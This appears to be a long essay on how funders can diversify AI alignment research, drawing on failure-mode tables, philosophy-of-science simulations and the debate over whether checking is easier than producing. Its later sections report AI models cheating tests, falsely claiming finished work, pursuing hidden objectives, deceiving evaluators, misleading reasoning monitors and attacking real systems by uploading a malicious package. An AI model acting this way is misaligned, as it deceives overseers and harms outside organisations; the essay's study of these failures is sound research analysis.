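- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Bad generalisation: good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour in new situations.

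Their table gives these results, where "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable:

| Technique | Safety cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
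| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques that fit current training share five failure modes, and two of the three have identical rows in the table. Funding one team on each would therefore give little protection against a mistaken assumption. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these problems, but Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to accept these drawbacks and suggest that public programmes might.

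### Where the table and the text disagree

Some entries in Dung and Mai's table don't match their text. In the table, iterated amplification is safe from early deception and collusion, but they write that the AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. The table leaves it unclear whether capability jumps are a problem for Scientist AI, but they write that the jumps are a problem, because a very capable system might develop goals anyway or do harm without them.

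These differences affect the conclusions. Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these approaches have the fewest failure modes. But according to the text, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering.

The paper also recommends research on combining debate with representation engineering, since together they would avoid almost all the failure modes. In the table, the only weakness that both clearly have is bad generalisation. A later passage implies that representation engineering doesn't have this weakness. The table is more convincing than that passage, because the main discussion of the technique calls bad generalisation a key concern and explains that the training might teach a model to deceive people more effectively.

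Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair that shares no failure mode in either the table or the main discussion, even if every unclear entry counts as a weakness. That makes them an attractive pair for a research portfolio, where each team can succeed separately. They may be less useful as two protections on one system, because Scientist AI needs a new kind of training, and a developer who finds it too expensive won't be able to combine the two.

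The analysis has other limits, many of which Dung and Mai admit. They call it exploratory and consider only a sample of techniques and failure modes. They leave out safety evaluations and methods that monitor an AI after training, although these may be among the best additions to the techniques in the table. Most of the table's entries are based on argument rather than experiments.

A "yes" also doesn't show how likely a failure is. Suppose two techniques share five failure modes, each with an independent 2% chance of occurring, so the chance of at least one occurring is about 10%. Another pair shares a single failure mode with a 40% chance. Counting failure modes would make the second pair look safer, but it is about four times as likely to meet a condition that threatens both techniques.

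The table is also limited because it compares techniques, while a funder chooses teams. Five teams could all work on representation engineering, or one team could work on debate this year and something else the next. A good team that finds a fatal flaw in its technique may switch to another, so the team can be less likely to fail than the technique. Even so, the table is a better starting point than a list of organisations because it focuses on what would make the work fail.

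### Experiments that measure overlap

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) has since directly tested one of these failure modes. It studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad training examples with harmless ones, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and adding an instruction to the bad examples that presents the behaviour as acceptable.

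All three remedies seemed to work on the usual test questions, but the bad behaviour could still return when a question resembled the original training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 22.3% when they asked it to put its answers in a template that looked like code. Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards did not fully solve the problem either. With the third remedy, both the added instruction and harmless instructions of a similar form could bring back the bad behaviour.

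If a funder had supported three teams, one for each remedy, and judged them by the usual questions, it would have counted three successes. The experiments were small and artificial, and Dubiński and colleagues say the remedies may still be worth using because they often reduce bad behaviour. But all three depend on changing what the model learns from examples, and this result supports Dung and Mai's suspicion that methods built on current training share weaknesses.

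Counting organisations may be a poor way to measure variety. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. It recommends measuring how similarly the models behave and checking whether that similarity predicts the failures that matter. Research teams aren't language models, but a funder who counts five grants to five institutions as five approaches may also be overestimating variety.

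Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured variety more directly, although their researchers were AI systems. They sorted each proposed method into a family and calculated the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the proposals are spread more evenly over more families. A funder could do the same with its grants. If five equal grants go to five families, the entropy is equivalent to having five approaches, but if four go to one family and the fifth to another, it is equivalent to having about 1.6.

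This kind of score depends on who groups the methods into families, and it doesn't measure whether the methods fail together. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, broader exploration was not associated with better results. That is only weak evidence against variety in alignment research, because their AI researchers could use benchmarks to quickly see which methods worked.

Knight and Leveson's method would give more direct evidence. Researchers could apply several teams' techniques to the same model, run the same tests, and count how often the techniques fail together. Suppose two techniques each fail on 100 of 1,000 tests. If their failures are unrelated, they should both fail on about 10, so the second technique would catch about 90 of the first one's failures. If they both fail on 60, the second would catch only 40. A funder could pay for this comparison without asking the teams to change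 their research. It would show shared failures on current models, but two techniques that fail separately now could still fail together on a much more capable system.

### Mapping the differences between teams

When researchers can't yet test their approaches, a funder has to compare the assumptions behind them. Krakovna's list of assumptions could be a starting point. The most important one is probably how closely future AI will resemble today's systems. A team that expects a close resemblance can experiment on current models. A team that doesn't has more reason to work on theory or safer designs, although experiments on current systems may still teach it something general.

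Krakovna's other items concern the best way to solve a safety problem:

- A team can work at different levels of abstraction. It might write down particular rules for an AI to follow, or look for a general method by which an AI could work out what people want.
- A team can define a concept directly or have the AI learn it from data. One proposal for limiting an AI's impact described the world with about 20 billion variables, while other researchers taught an AI to do a backflip by asking people which attempts looked better.
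- A team can assume that future AI will be a single unified agent or a collection of separate parts. With separate parts, developers could limit what each part can do and use some parts to check others.

Krakovna suggests giving an AI both an explicit rule about something obvious, such as keeping the air breathable, and a more general understanding of harm. Air pollution would then count as bad for two reasons, so the AI might still avoid it if one specification failed.

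Krakovna also used the list to find gaps. In 2017 she thought too few people were working on modular AI or on less common kinds of learning algorithm. Most proposals for avoiding side effects were at a middle level of abstraction, and she wanted a more precise definition of a side effect. She thought the work on reward hacking, where an AI scores well without doing what its designers wanted, was too abstract and needed more experiments. Some of these gaps may have closed since then, so a funder should use her method to look for current ones.

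Each of Dung and Mai's failure modes implies an assumption that can be added to the list. For example, a technique that fails when evaluation is hard assumes that evaluation is fairly easy. A funder could make a table of teams and assumptions, mark which assumptions each team depends on, and estimate how likely each assumption is to be true.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that future AI will resemble today's, a 50% chance that people will be able to evaluate its work, and a 50% chance that its internal workings will be readable, all independent. Three teams are funded, and each can succeed only if the first two conditions hold, in which case it has a 25% chance. Each team's overall chance of success is therefore 10%.

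A fourth team of the same kind would add 4.2 percentage points to the total chance of success. A team that also needs future AI to resemble today's, but relies on readable internal workings instead of evaluation, has the same 10% chance of success and would add 7.1 points. A completely unrelated team with a 10% chance would add only slightly more, 7.7 points, so two teams can share an assumption and both be worth funding if that assumption is likely to be true. A team that can succeed only if future AI doesn't resemble today's would add 8 points, although its own chance of success is only 8%.

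The funder should fill in such a page for each project, because views can differ a lot within one organisation. Krakovna found this when she tried to place research groups on a scale of how much they expected future AI to resemble today's. Teams may also describe their assumptions too generously, especially if they know the funder rewards variety. The funder can check this by asking each team what result would make it give up its approach. If three supposedly different teams all name the same result, the funder has probably found a shared assumption.

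The page will also leave out any assumption that everyone takes for granted. Knight and Leveson's programmers didn't know they were making the same mistakes, and asking them what they had assumed wouldn't have revealed those mistakes. A funder could pay a few researchers independent of the teams to look for a single situation in which all the approaches would fail.

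## How research communities converge, and how much teams should share

Researchers can all end up with the same approach without anyone being careless. If they each pick the approach that looks most promising and agree on which one that is, nobody will work on the others. Philosophers of science have studied this problem with simple mathematical models and computer simulations, and have asked whether researchers might spread out more if they knew less about each other's work.

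### When everyone joins the favourite

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses them. But in this story only model-building can reveal the structure, so they never find it.

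In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds depends on how many people use it:

p(n) = P(1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of people, P is the chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes at most one of the two methods can work, so the chance that one succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and P is 50% for X-rays and 30% for model-building. If all 20 use X-rays, the chance of success is 49%. If 11 use X-rays and nine build models, it is 69.5%, the highest of any split. The last nine chemists would have added less than five points to the X-ray method, but they give model-building a 25% chance. Yet a chemist who compares the methods without considering what the others are doing will choose X-rays, because one person has about a 9% chance with X-rays and 5% with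 models.

Kitcher then imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a crowded method is less attractive. Chemists will leave the X-ray method until 14 remain and six are building models. The chance of success is then 68%, almost as high as with the best division. As a group, these selfish chemists do much better than chemists who each choose the method more likely to succeed.

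This doesn't work if a method needs several people before it has much chance of success. In another version of the model, progress is slow at first, speeds up and then levels off. Suppose there are 100 chemists, and each method needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, again 50% and 30%. Putting at least 30 people on each method would give the chemists an 80% chance of success. But if they all start with X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize, and anyone who leaves alone has only about a 0.1% chance. If seven left together, each would have about a 0.6% chance.

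Kitcher's solution was to have laboratory directors who can move their whole staff to another method. A funder can do much the same by paying for a complete new team.

### Credit for being first

Michael Strevens applied a similar analysis to the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets almost all the credit. According to *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a set of lecture slides, he concluded that the rule encourages a useful variety of methods.

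For example, suppose ten equally able researchers work on the same method, which has a 50% chance of success. Each has a 5% chance of making the discovery. One of them could instead work alone on an unrelated method with a 10% chance of success. Suppose she finishes first half the time when both methods succeed. Her chance of getting the credit is then 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.25), or 7.5%, which is better than her chance if she stays with the group. The rule gives her no credit when she finishes second, which is also when the field gains little from her work.

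These models assume that scientists know a lot. Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists, for example, have to know each method's chance of success and how many people are using it. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a research summary by Michael Weisberg, reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two important assumptions and got quite different behaviour. They concluded that Kitcher's and Strevens's models don't show that the priority rule produces the best division of labour.

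In alignment, nobody can yet award credit for a solution that works on far more capable systems, so researchers earn credit mostly by impressing colleagues, employers and funders. If those people favour the leading approach, the wish for credit will lead researchers to work on that approach instead of spreading out across different ones.

### How one unlucky result can end a search

The chemists' estimates of the two methods never change in Kitcher's model. In practice, researchers learn from results and may give up on a good approach after an unlucky start. Zollman (2007) studied this with computer simulations and found that a group of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

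In the simulations, scientists know that method A works 50% of the time. Method B is new and works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, each scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method they think is better, then updates their confidence using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

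The two methods are so similar that about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials of B produce fewer than 500 successes. Suppose ten scientists all favour B, but none is more than 59% confident that it is better. Together they try it 10,000 times and get 4,950 successes, when they should expect 5,010. The chance of a result at least this bad is about 12%. Each scientist should multiply their odds that B is better by about 0.67, which lowers 59% confidence to 49%.

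If all ten see all the results, they all switch to A. They learn nothing new about B by using A, so they never discover their mistake. If they instead form a ring, where each sees only their own results and those of two neighbours, an unlucky batch reaches three people instead of ten. Some of the others will probably keep using B, and their later results may persuade their colleagues to return to it.

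The disadvantage of a ring is that good results also spread slowly. In 2010 Zollman showed that strong initial beliefs have a similar effect to limited communication, because a stubborn scientist keeps testing an approach that others have dropped. But a group needs to agree eventually, and Zollman warned, as quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that combining the two makes the disagreement last too long and leaves the group worse off than using either alone.

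### How far the result holds

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of parameter values. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when method B worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when it worked 52.5% of the time. In larger groups the ring had little advantage even when the methods were almost equal. A fully connected group of 100 scientists reached the right answer in 99.1% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while a ring of 100 always reached it but took 1,977.

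Limited communication helps only when learning is hard, because there are few scientists, little data or hardly any difference between the methods. Alignment may be such a case, because it is a small field with weak feedback. But Rosenstock and colleagues think scientists with too little good data should be reluctant to ignore any of it. They prefer to have some people keep exploring the less popular method, or to require more evidence before anyone drops it. A related model gives some support to this. When scientists tried the method they thought worse 5% of the time, those connected in a ring did better than a fully connected group, but at 35% the fully connected group did better.

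A funder can protect a team from pressure to converge by promising it several years of funding for an approach that has gone out of fashion. The team can then read everyone else's results without having to switch to their approaches.

Isolation also doesn't help when a test misleads everyone who runs it. In Zollman's simulations, misleading results come from chance, so more data eventually corrects them. But if a method looks good on current AI models and fails on stronger ones, ten isolated teams may each test it on current models and reach the same wrong conclusion.

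The best-known historical example is also weaker than it looked. Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, but for decades doctors blamed acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. He had used a stain that doesn't show these bacteria well, and according to the usual account his study ended the search for them until the 1980s. Zollman used this as an example of a mistaken result that spread too widely.

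In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann analysed English-language publications from the ten years before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Other scientists had failed to repeat its early results, and treatments that reduced acid seemed to help. Two researchers had warned about the stain, and Palmer cited their paper. Radomski and colleagues add that other examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

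### Followers and mavericks

In Zollman's model, scientists choose between two known methods. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who have to find good approaches. Each square on their grid is one of 10,201 possible approaches to a single topic, and its height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. The grid is flat except for two hills.

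They compared three kinds of scientist. Independent scientists ignore everyone else and try to move uphill. Followers move to the best nearby approach that somebody has already tried. Mavericks avoid approaches that anyone has tried.

| Type of scientist | Runs in which ten found both peaks | Average steps needed when they did | Share of the hills explored by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 6,075 | 24% after 500 steps |
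| Follower | 0% | None succeeded | 17% after 1,000 steps |
| Maverick | 99% | 80 | 90% after 200 steps |

Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers also raised the share explored from 17% to 28%, partly because the followers could use the trails the mavericks left.

In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, a community made up only of mavericks did best. They still concluded that the best community would probably contain many followers and a few mavericks. That conclusion depends on a further assumption, that mavericks cost more because they can't borrow as much equipment or background work from others.

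In 2015 Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson identified errors behind the earlier conclusion about dividing labour, and argued that deliberately looking for novelty need not be the best strategy. The same year, Johanna Thoma blamed the success of the all-maverick community on implausible modelling choices. In her own model, a mixture of people who explored new areas and people who worked near others did help under some conditions. In 2017 Samuli Pöyhönen found that variety helped only when the problem was hard enough. A funder therefore shouldn't use the original figures to decide how many unusual teams to support. A field plausibly still needs some of them, but the right number depends on details that nobody knows for alignment.

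### What teams gain by sharing

The mavericks also show why secrecy can reduce variety. They can avoid old approaches only if earlier scientists have left a record of them, which Weisberg and Muldoon compare to publications.

Suppose there are ten equally promising experiments and five teams that each choose one at random. On average, they will cover only 4.1 different experiments, because teams will sometimes choose the same one. With ten teams, the average is 6.5. If the teams share their plans, they can each choose a different experiment, so five teams can cover five and ten teams can cover all ten. Teams that publish their failures also save others from repeating them, although a second attempt can be worthwhile if the first team may have made a mistake. Sharing also lets teams combine their work, as the Manhattan Project did with its uranium plants.

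Teams can share some kinds of information without becoming more alike. A list of what each team has tried helps the others avoid repeating it. Sharing a ranking of approaches is more likely to make every team choose the top one, particularly if the ranking comes from a respected researcher early on.

Alignment researchers have argued about whether their efforts "stack", meaning whether several people's work adds up along one path. Nate Soares of MIRI described a deliberately crude model in which every leading researcher's path would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of work. If the deadline is ten years away, starting more paths doesn't help. The researchers would have to join one path and finish it sooner, which is possible only if they can do parts of the work at the same time.

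Others replied that some visions might pay off much faster, so trying many gives a good chance of at least one early success. One participant simulated projects whose results vary enormously and found that the best result rose roughly in proportion to the number of projects. How fast it rises depends on how extreme the variation is. For a Pareto distribution, a standard model of such results, doubling a large number of projects multiplies the expected best result by about 2^(1/α), where a smaller α means more extreme variation. That is 1.88 if α is 1.1, but only 1.41 if α is 2.

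Another participant thought that any rigorous vision would improve the odds if developers used it, and rejected the idea that a vision either succeeds or fails. If so, it would be better to strengthen existing approaches and persuade AI companies to adopt them than to keep starting new ones. This challenges the portfolio argument, which rests on the idea that the field needs one complete success.

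### When agreement is a good sign

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people who stay in the field longer tend to reach similar views. In a podcast interview, he said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on essentially the same problem of what abstraction is and where people's basic concepts of the world come from. He compared this to convergent evolution because the three had started from very different directions.

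If he is right, a funder who pays people to be different may be moving them away from the most important problem. But this kind of agreement is good evidence only if the researchers reached it independently. Suppose there are ten possible problems and one is the real obstacle. Each of three researchers has a 40% chance of identifying it and is otherwise equally likely to choose any of the other nine. If all three choose the same problem independently, there is a 96% chance that they are right, but if two of them copied the third, the chance is only 40%.

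If there is even a 10% chance that all three researchers took their choice of problem from a common source, their agreement makes it only 61% likely that they are right. A common source is hard to rule out because alignment is a small field in which people read the same forums and often talk to each other. A funder could ask each researcher what first led them to the problem and what they had read by then.

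Wentworth was also describing agreement about the problem. Three teams can try to solve the same problem by different methods, and that may be what a funder wants. The funder has more reason to worry if all three choose the same method before anyone has tested the alternatives.

### What a funder can change

Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that how scientists divide their work depends partly on institutions, not only on individual choices that happen to work out well together. A funder is one such institution, and it can influence how teams divide the research without telling each one what to study.

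Teams can work separately for a while and then share everything. The Event Horizon Telescope project did this when it produced the first image of a black hole. Four teams made images from the same data without consulting each other and then compared them. The similarities between the images were more convincing because no team had been able to copy another's.

In a 2015 experiment, Boudreau and Lakhani compared early and late sharing among programmers working on a computational biology problem. Programmers who shared solutions along the way were good at improving existing approaches but explored a narrower range. This suggests that teams should keep their early ideas separate and share more once each has something to test. But alignment projects last much longer than a programming contest, so a long period of secrecy could waste years. A funder might ask teams to develop their first plans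 separately, then publish their methods and failures every few months.

Ellerman, in *Parallel Experimentation*, recommends keeping experiments partly separate, comparing their results and passing useful discoveries between them. He takes the idea from the biologist Sewall Wright, who noticed that animal breeders divide a large herd into smaller ones. Each small herd can develop differently, and when one produces an especially good animal, the breeder crosses it into the others. Mixing the herds all the time would erase their differences.

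A common benchmark lets a funder compare teams, but it can also lead every team to work towards the same score. Alignment has nothing as reliable as the temperature measurement that showed the tokamak was ahead of other fusion designs, so a funder shouldn't rely on one score. It could use several benchmarks, keep some tests secret, and fund at least one team that tries to show what the benchmarks miss.

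Averaging reviewers' scores tends to favour proposals that nobody dislikes. Suppose five reviewers each give a familiar proposal 6 out of 10, while an unusual one gets 9, 9, 3, 3 and 3. The familiar proposal wins by 6 to 5.4, although two reviewers thought the other was excellent. If each reviewer could choose one grant independently, the unusual proposal might get funded.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers disagree enough for giving them separate budgets to make a difference. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported that 43 reviewers who assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health showed no agreement about which were better. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers might have agreed more if some had been clearly bad. Separate budgets also achieve little if the same people trained all the reviewers, and they can let weak proposals through when a reviewer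 has poor judgement.

**Lotteries.** A funder can reject unsound proposals and choose at random among the rest, as Krakovna suggested. Suppose 20 proposals are sound, 15 of them use the popular approach, and the funder can afford five grants. A panel that prefers the popular approach might give it all five. A lottery has an 81% chance of choosing at least one proposal that doesn't use it.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some of its grants since 2013, so the method is practical, but there is little evidence on whether it leads to more discoveries. A lottery also can't fund ideas that nobody submits, and it reproduces any imbalance among the applicants. In the example, the popular approach would still get nearly four of the five grants on average. Funders who can tell the approaches apart should therefore set aside some money for each and hold a separate lottery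 within each group, saving the wider lottery for proposals they can't classify or compare.

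## Recognising success, and the harm an extra team can do

A funder can choose teams by lottery, but developers shouldn't choose an alignment method that way, because they need to know that the method works. The calculation that gives five teams a 41% chance of success assumes that everyone can tell which team, if any, has succeeded. If they can't, an extra team may only add another failed method that people could mistake for a solution.

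### When a test can pass a failure

Suppose each team produces one proposal, which has a 10% chance of working. A test passes 90% of the proposals that work and 20% of those that don't, and developers adopt one of the passing proposals at random.

With one team, the chance of adopting a working solution is 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%, and the chance of adopting a false pass is 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%. Two-thirds of passes are therefore false. Adding teams makes it more likely that something passes, but doesn't change this proportion.

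| Teams | Working solution adopted | False pass adopted | Nothing adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 2 | 16% | 31% | 53% |
| 5 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| 10 | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% | 0.2% |

Extra teams then help only if the gain from adopting a working solution is more than twice the loss from adopting a false one, both measured against adopting neither. Going from one team to five nearly triples the expected benefit if the gain is three times the loss, and nearly triples the expected harm if the two are equal.

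How much harm a false pass does depends on what developers would do if nothing passed. If they would wait, a false pass could cause a catastrophe they would otherwise have avoided. If they would build the dangerous system anyway, a false pass changes much less, and the case for extra teams is stronger.

The test's false passes matter more than the good solutions it rejects. If it passed every working solution instead of 90%, the share of passing proposals that work would rise only from 33% to 36%. If it passed 10% of the proposals that don't work instead of 20%, that share would rise to 50%. If it passed only 2% of them, the share would be 83%, and five teams would have a 36% chance of giving developers a working solution and a 7% chance of giving them one that doesn't work.

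Further tests help if they catch different failures. Suppose a proposal passes three tests, each as accurate as the first. If the tests make unrelated mistakes, the chance that the proposal works is 33% after one pass, 69% after two and 91% after three. If the tests always agree with each other, the chance stays at 33%. A reviewer who wrongly assumed that the tests' mistakes were unrelated would then be 91% confident in a proposal with a 33% chance of working.

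Developers could also adopt the proposal with the best score instead of choosing at random. This usually gives them a better proposal, but the winner's score exaggerates its quality by more as the number of teams grows. Suppose true quality and test error both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. With five teams, the best score is on average 1.64 points above the mean, of which 0.82 comes from true quality and 0.82 from luck. With twenty teams, it is 2.64 points above the mean, with 1.32 from each.

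### Whether checking is easier than producing

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that alignment research has no "recognition function" to distinguish real progress, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He thought that nearly all researchers in the field choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He also argued that hiring brilliant people from other fields for $5 million each wouldn't solve this, because neither they nor the funders could tell good alignment work from bad.

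Extra teams could make reviews less accurate by using up reviewers' time. Suppose reviewers with only five proposals to check let through 10% of the failures, but with twenty they are hurried and let through 30%. The chance of adopting a working solution then falls from 31% with five teams to 25% with twenty, and the chance of adopting one that doesn't work rises from 31% to 75%.

Yudkowsky was slightly more hopeful about promising large rewards for good work once it is done, separate from grants to people who might do it. Someone would still have to recognise the good work, but they would have longer to decide.

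He also expects tests on current AI to miss many of the problems of a superhuman system. One such problem is an AI that behaves well to deceive the people testing it. He reasoned that if this problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the others will first appear after it does. Once that happens, people can't rely on the AI's behaviour to tell them whether a method has worked. He doesn't think they can check a superhuman AI's plans by reading them, either. He argued that if people can foresee all the effects of a plan, the AI that produced it is much weaker than they are in that area.

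Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that many projects make no progress on the main difficulties. But he thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong about checking and clearly overconfident, because verification is "much, much easier than generation" in practically every field of research and development.

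Christiano also separated two claims he thought Yudkowsky often treated as one. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Researchers already have small models of alignment failures to work on, standards for understanding an AI's internal workings they can't yet meet, and theoretical questions they can't yet answer. They can also study deception in advance, and if they solve it, they can then study the problems it would have hidden. He conceded that experiments don't clearly show which of the small models resemble the real problem.

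Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, took a similar view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that evaluation is easier than generation, and that this very general principle holds for alignment research. This was one of his reasons for wanting to align an AI just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can, and then let it do the research.

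In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth objected that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. People who study algorithms often believe it is because they think about problems such as solving equations or guessing a password, which belong to a class that mathematicians define by how easy the answers are to check. Wentworth's counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

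One commenter answered that a buyer doesn't have to accept a borderline case. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one barely over that height can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a reviewer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop. The commenter also cited the ordinary experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one.

Wentworth replied that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He said almost nobody would feel competent to review if they faced a death sentence for missing one. The commenter answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. Wentworth also thought sending work back would fail against an opponent who was looking for flaws the reviewer would miss. A deceptive AI could be such an opponent. Human alignment teams usually aren't, although they have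 a reason to present their work well.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth said that if checking were generally easy, people could safely delegate almost any kind of work, and he doesn't believe they can. Everyday goods can have flaws that buyers never notice. But checking may still be easier than producing, because a buyer might find it even harder to make a better refrigerator than to find the flaws in an existing one.

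Even if Christiano is right that checking is easier than producing in almost every field of research, that isn't enough to support the portfolio argument. In the five-team example, each team has a 10% chance of producing a solution, while the test classifies 81% of proposals correctly. Checking is much easier there, yet two-thirds of the proposals that pass are false. When few proposals work, even a fairly accurate test can let through more failures than successes.

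### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could send questions to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data. The result suggests that outside reviewers can find a serious flaw if they have enough access, though these teams knew there was something to look for, and the model was far from superhuman.

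AI systems have also begun to do alignment research whose results people can check quickly. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, AI agents did better than human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found fixes for ten known alignment failures. For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap in safety, compared with 20% for human researchers. The best fixes also worked on tests that Claude hadn't used during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Shared tests can therefore identify useful methods for fixing known failures, but they help less with failures that nobody has thought of.

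Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider what happens when AI takes over more of the research. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear standard of success. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but on others their judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues put two important parts of alignment research in the second group:

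- Researchers have to judge how much an indirect measure, such as an AI's honesty in tests, says about its behaviour in the world.
- They then have to combine many results into one estimate of risk, although the results may share assumptions, methods and data.

The estimate can be badly wrong even if every individual result is right, as it was for the reviewer who thought three identical tests were independent. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes a mistake. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, until experiments and a better theory led them to give up the idea. In alignment, a mistake may lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

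Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in an AI's research than in people's. Training an AI on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might give the file for a deception test a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

Some of Bowkis and colleagues' evidence comes from current models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29%. Bowkis and colleagues admit that people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. The figures show that models sometimes misreport their work. Nobody has measured how often reviewers would accept a false alignment solution, so the 20% in the example is a guess.

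A report that Anthropic published after August 2026 gives a more worrying example. In four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models attacked real organisations' systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

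Anthropic also misread the evidence at first, calling the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic also tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled them too.

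These incidents support Yudkowsky's claim that people can approve a system without seeing what is wrong with it. They also support Christiano's claim that people learn from failures, since Anthropic could study the records and add tests for the same behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But Anthropic is cautious about this improvement, because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

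### Whether developers use a solution

A working solution protects nobody if developers don't use it. Dung and Mai expect cost to discourage companies from using some techniques, and developers may also doubt that a solution works.

Finding a solution is a best-shot good, but using it may not be. Suppose there are five leading developers, each has an 80% chance of using any solution, and their decisions are independent. If only one needs to use it, at least one almost certainly will. If all five need to, the chance is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. With five research teams, the chance that at least one team finds a solution and all five developers use it is 41% × 33%, or about 13%.

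Doubling the number of teams to ten would raise this to 21%, while increasing each developer's chance of using the solution to 95% would raise it to 32%. So once there are several teams, a funder may do more good by paying for work that makes a method cheaper or easier to apply than by funding another team. A law requiring every developer to use the method could have the same effect, if regulators could tell whether the method worked.

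Yudkowsky thinks one careful company won't be enough. In the MIRI essay, he imagined DeepMind discovering a dangerous plan inside its system and refusing to run it, and Facebook's AI laboratory destroying the world with its own system two years later. Christiano disagreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought aligned systems could reduce the danger from other people's AI by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking opportunities that a dangerous AI could otherwise use to grow. If he is right, the most capable developers have to adopt the solution, but not every other developer does.

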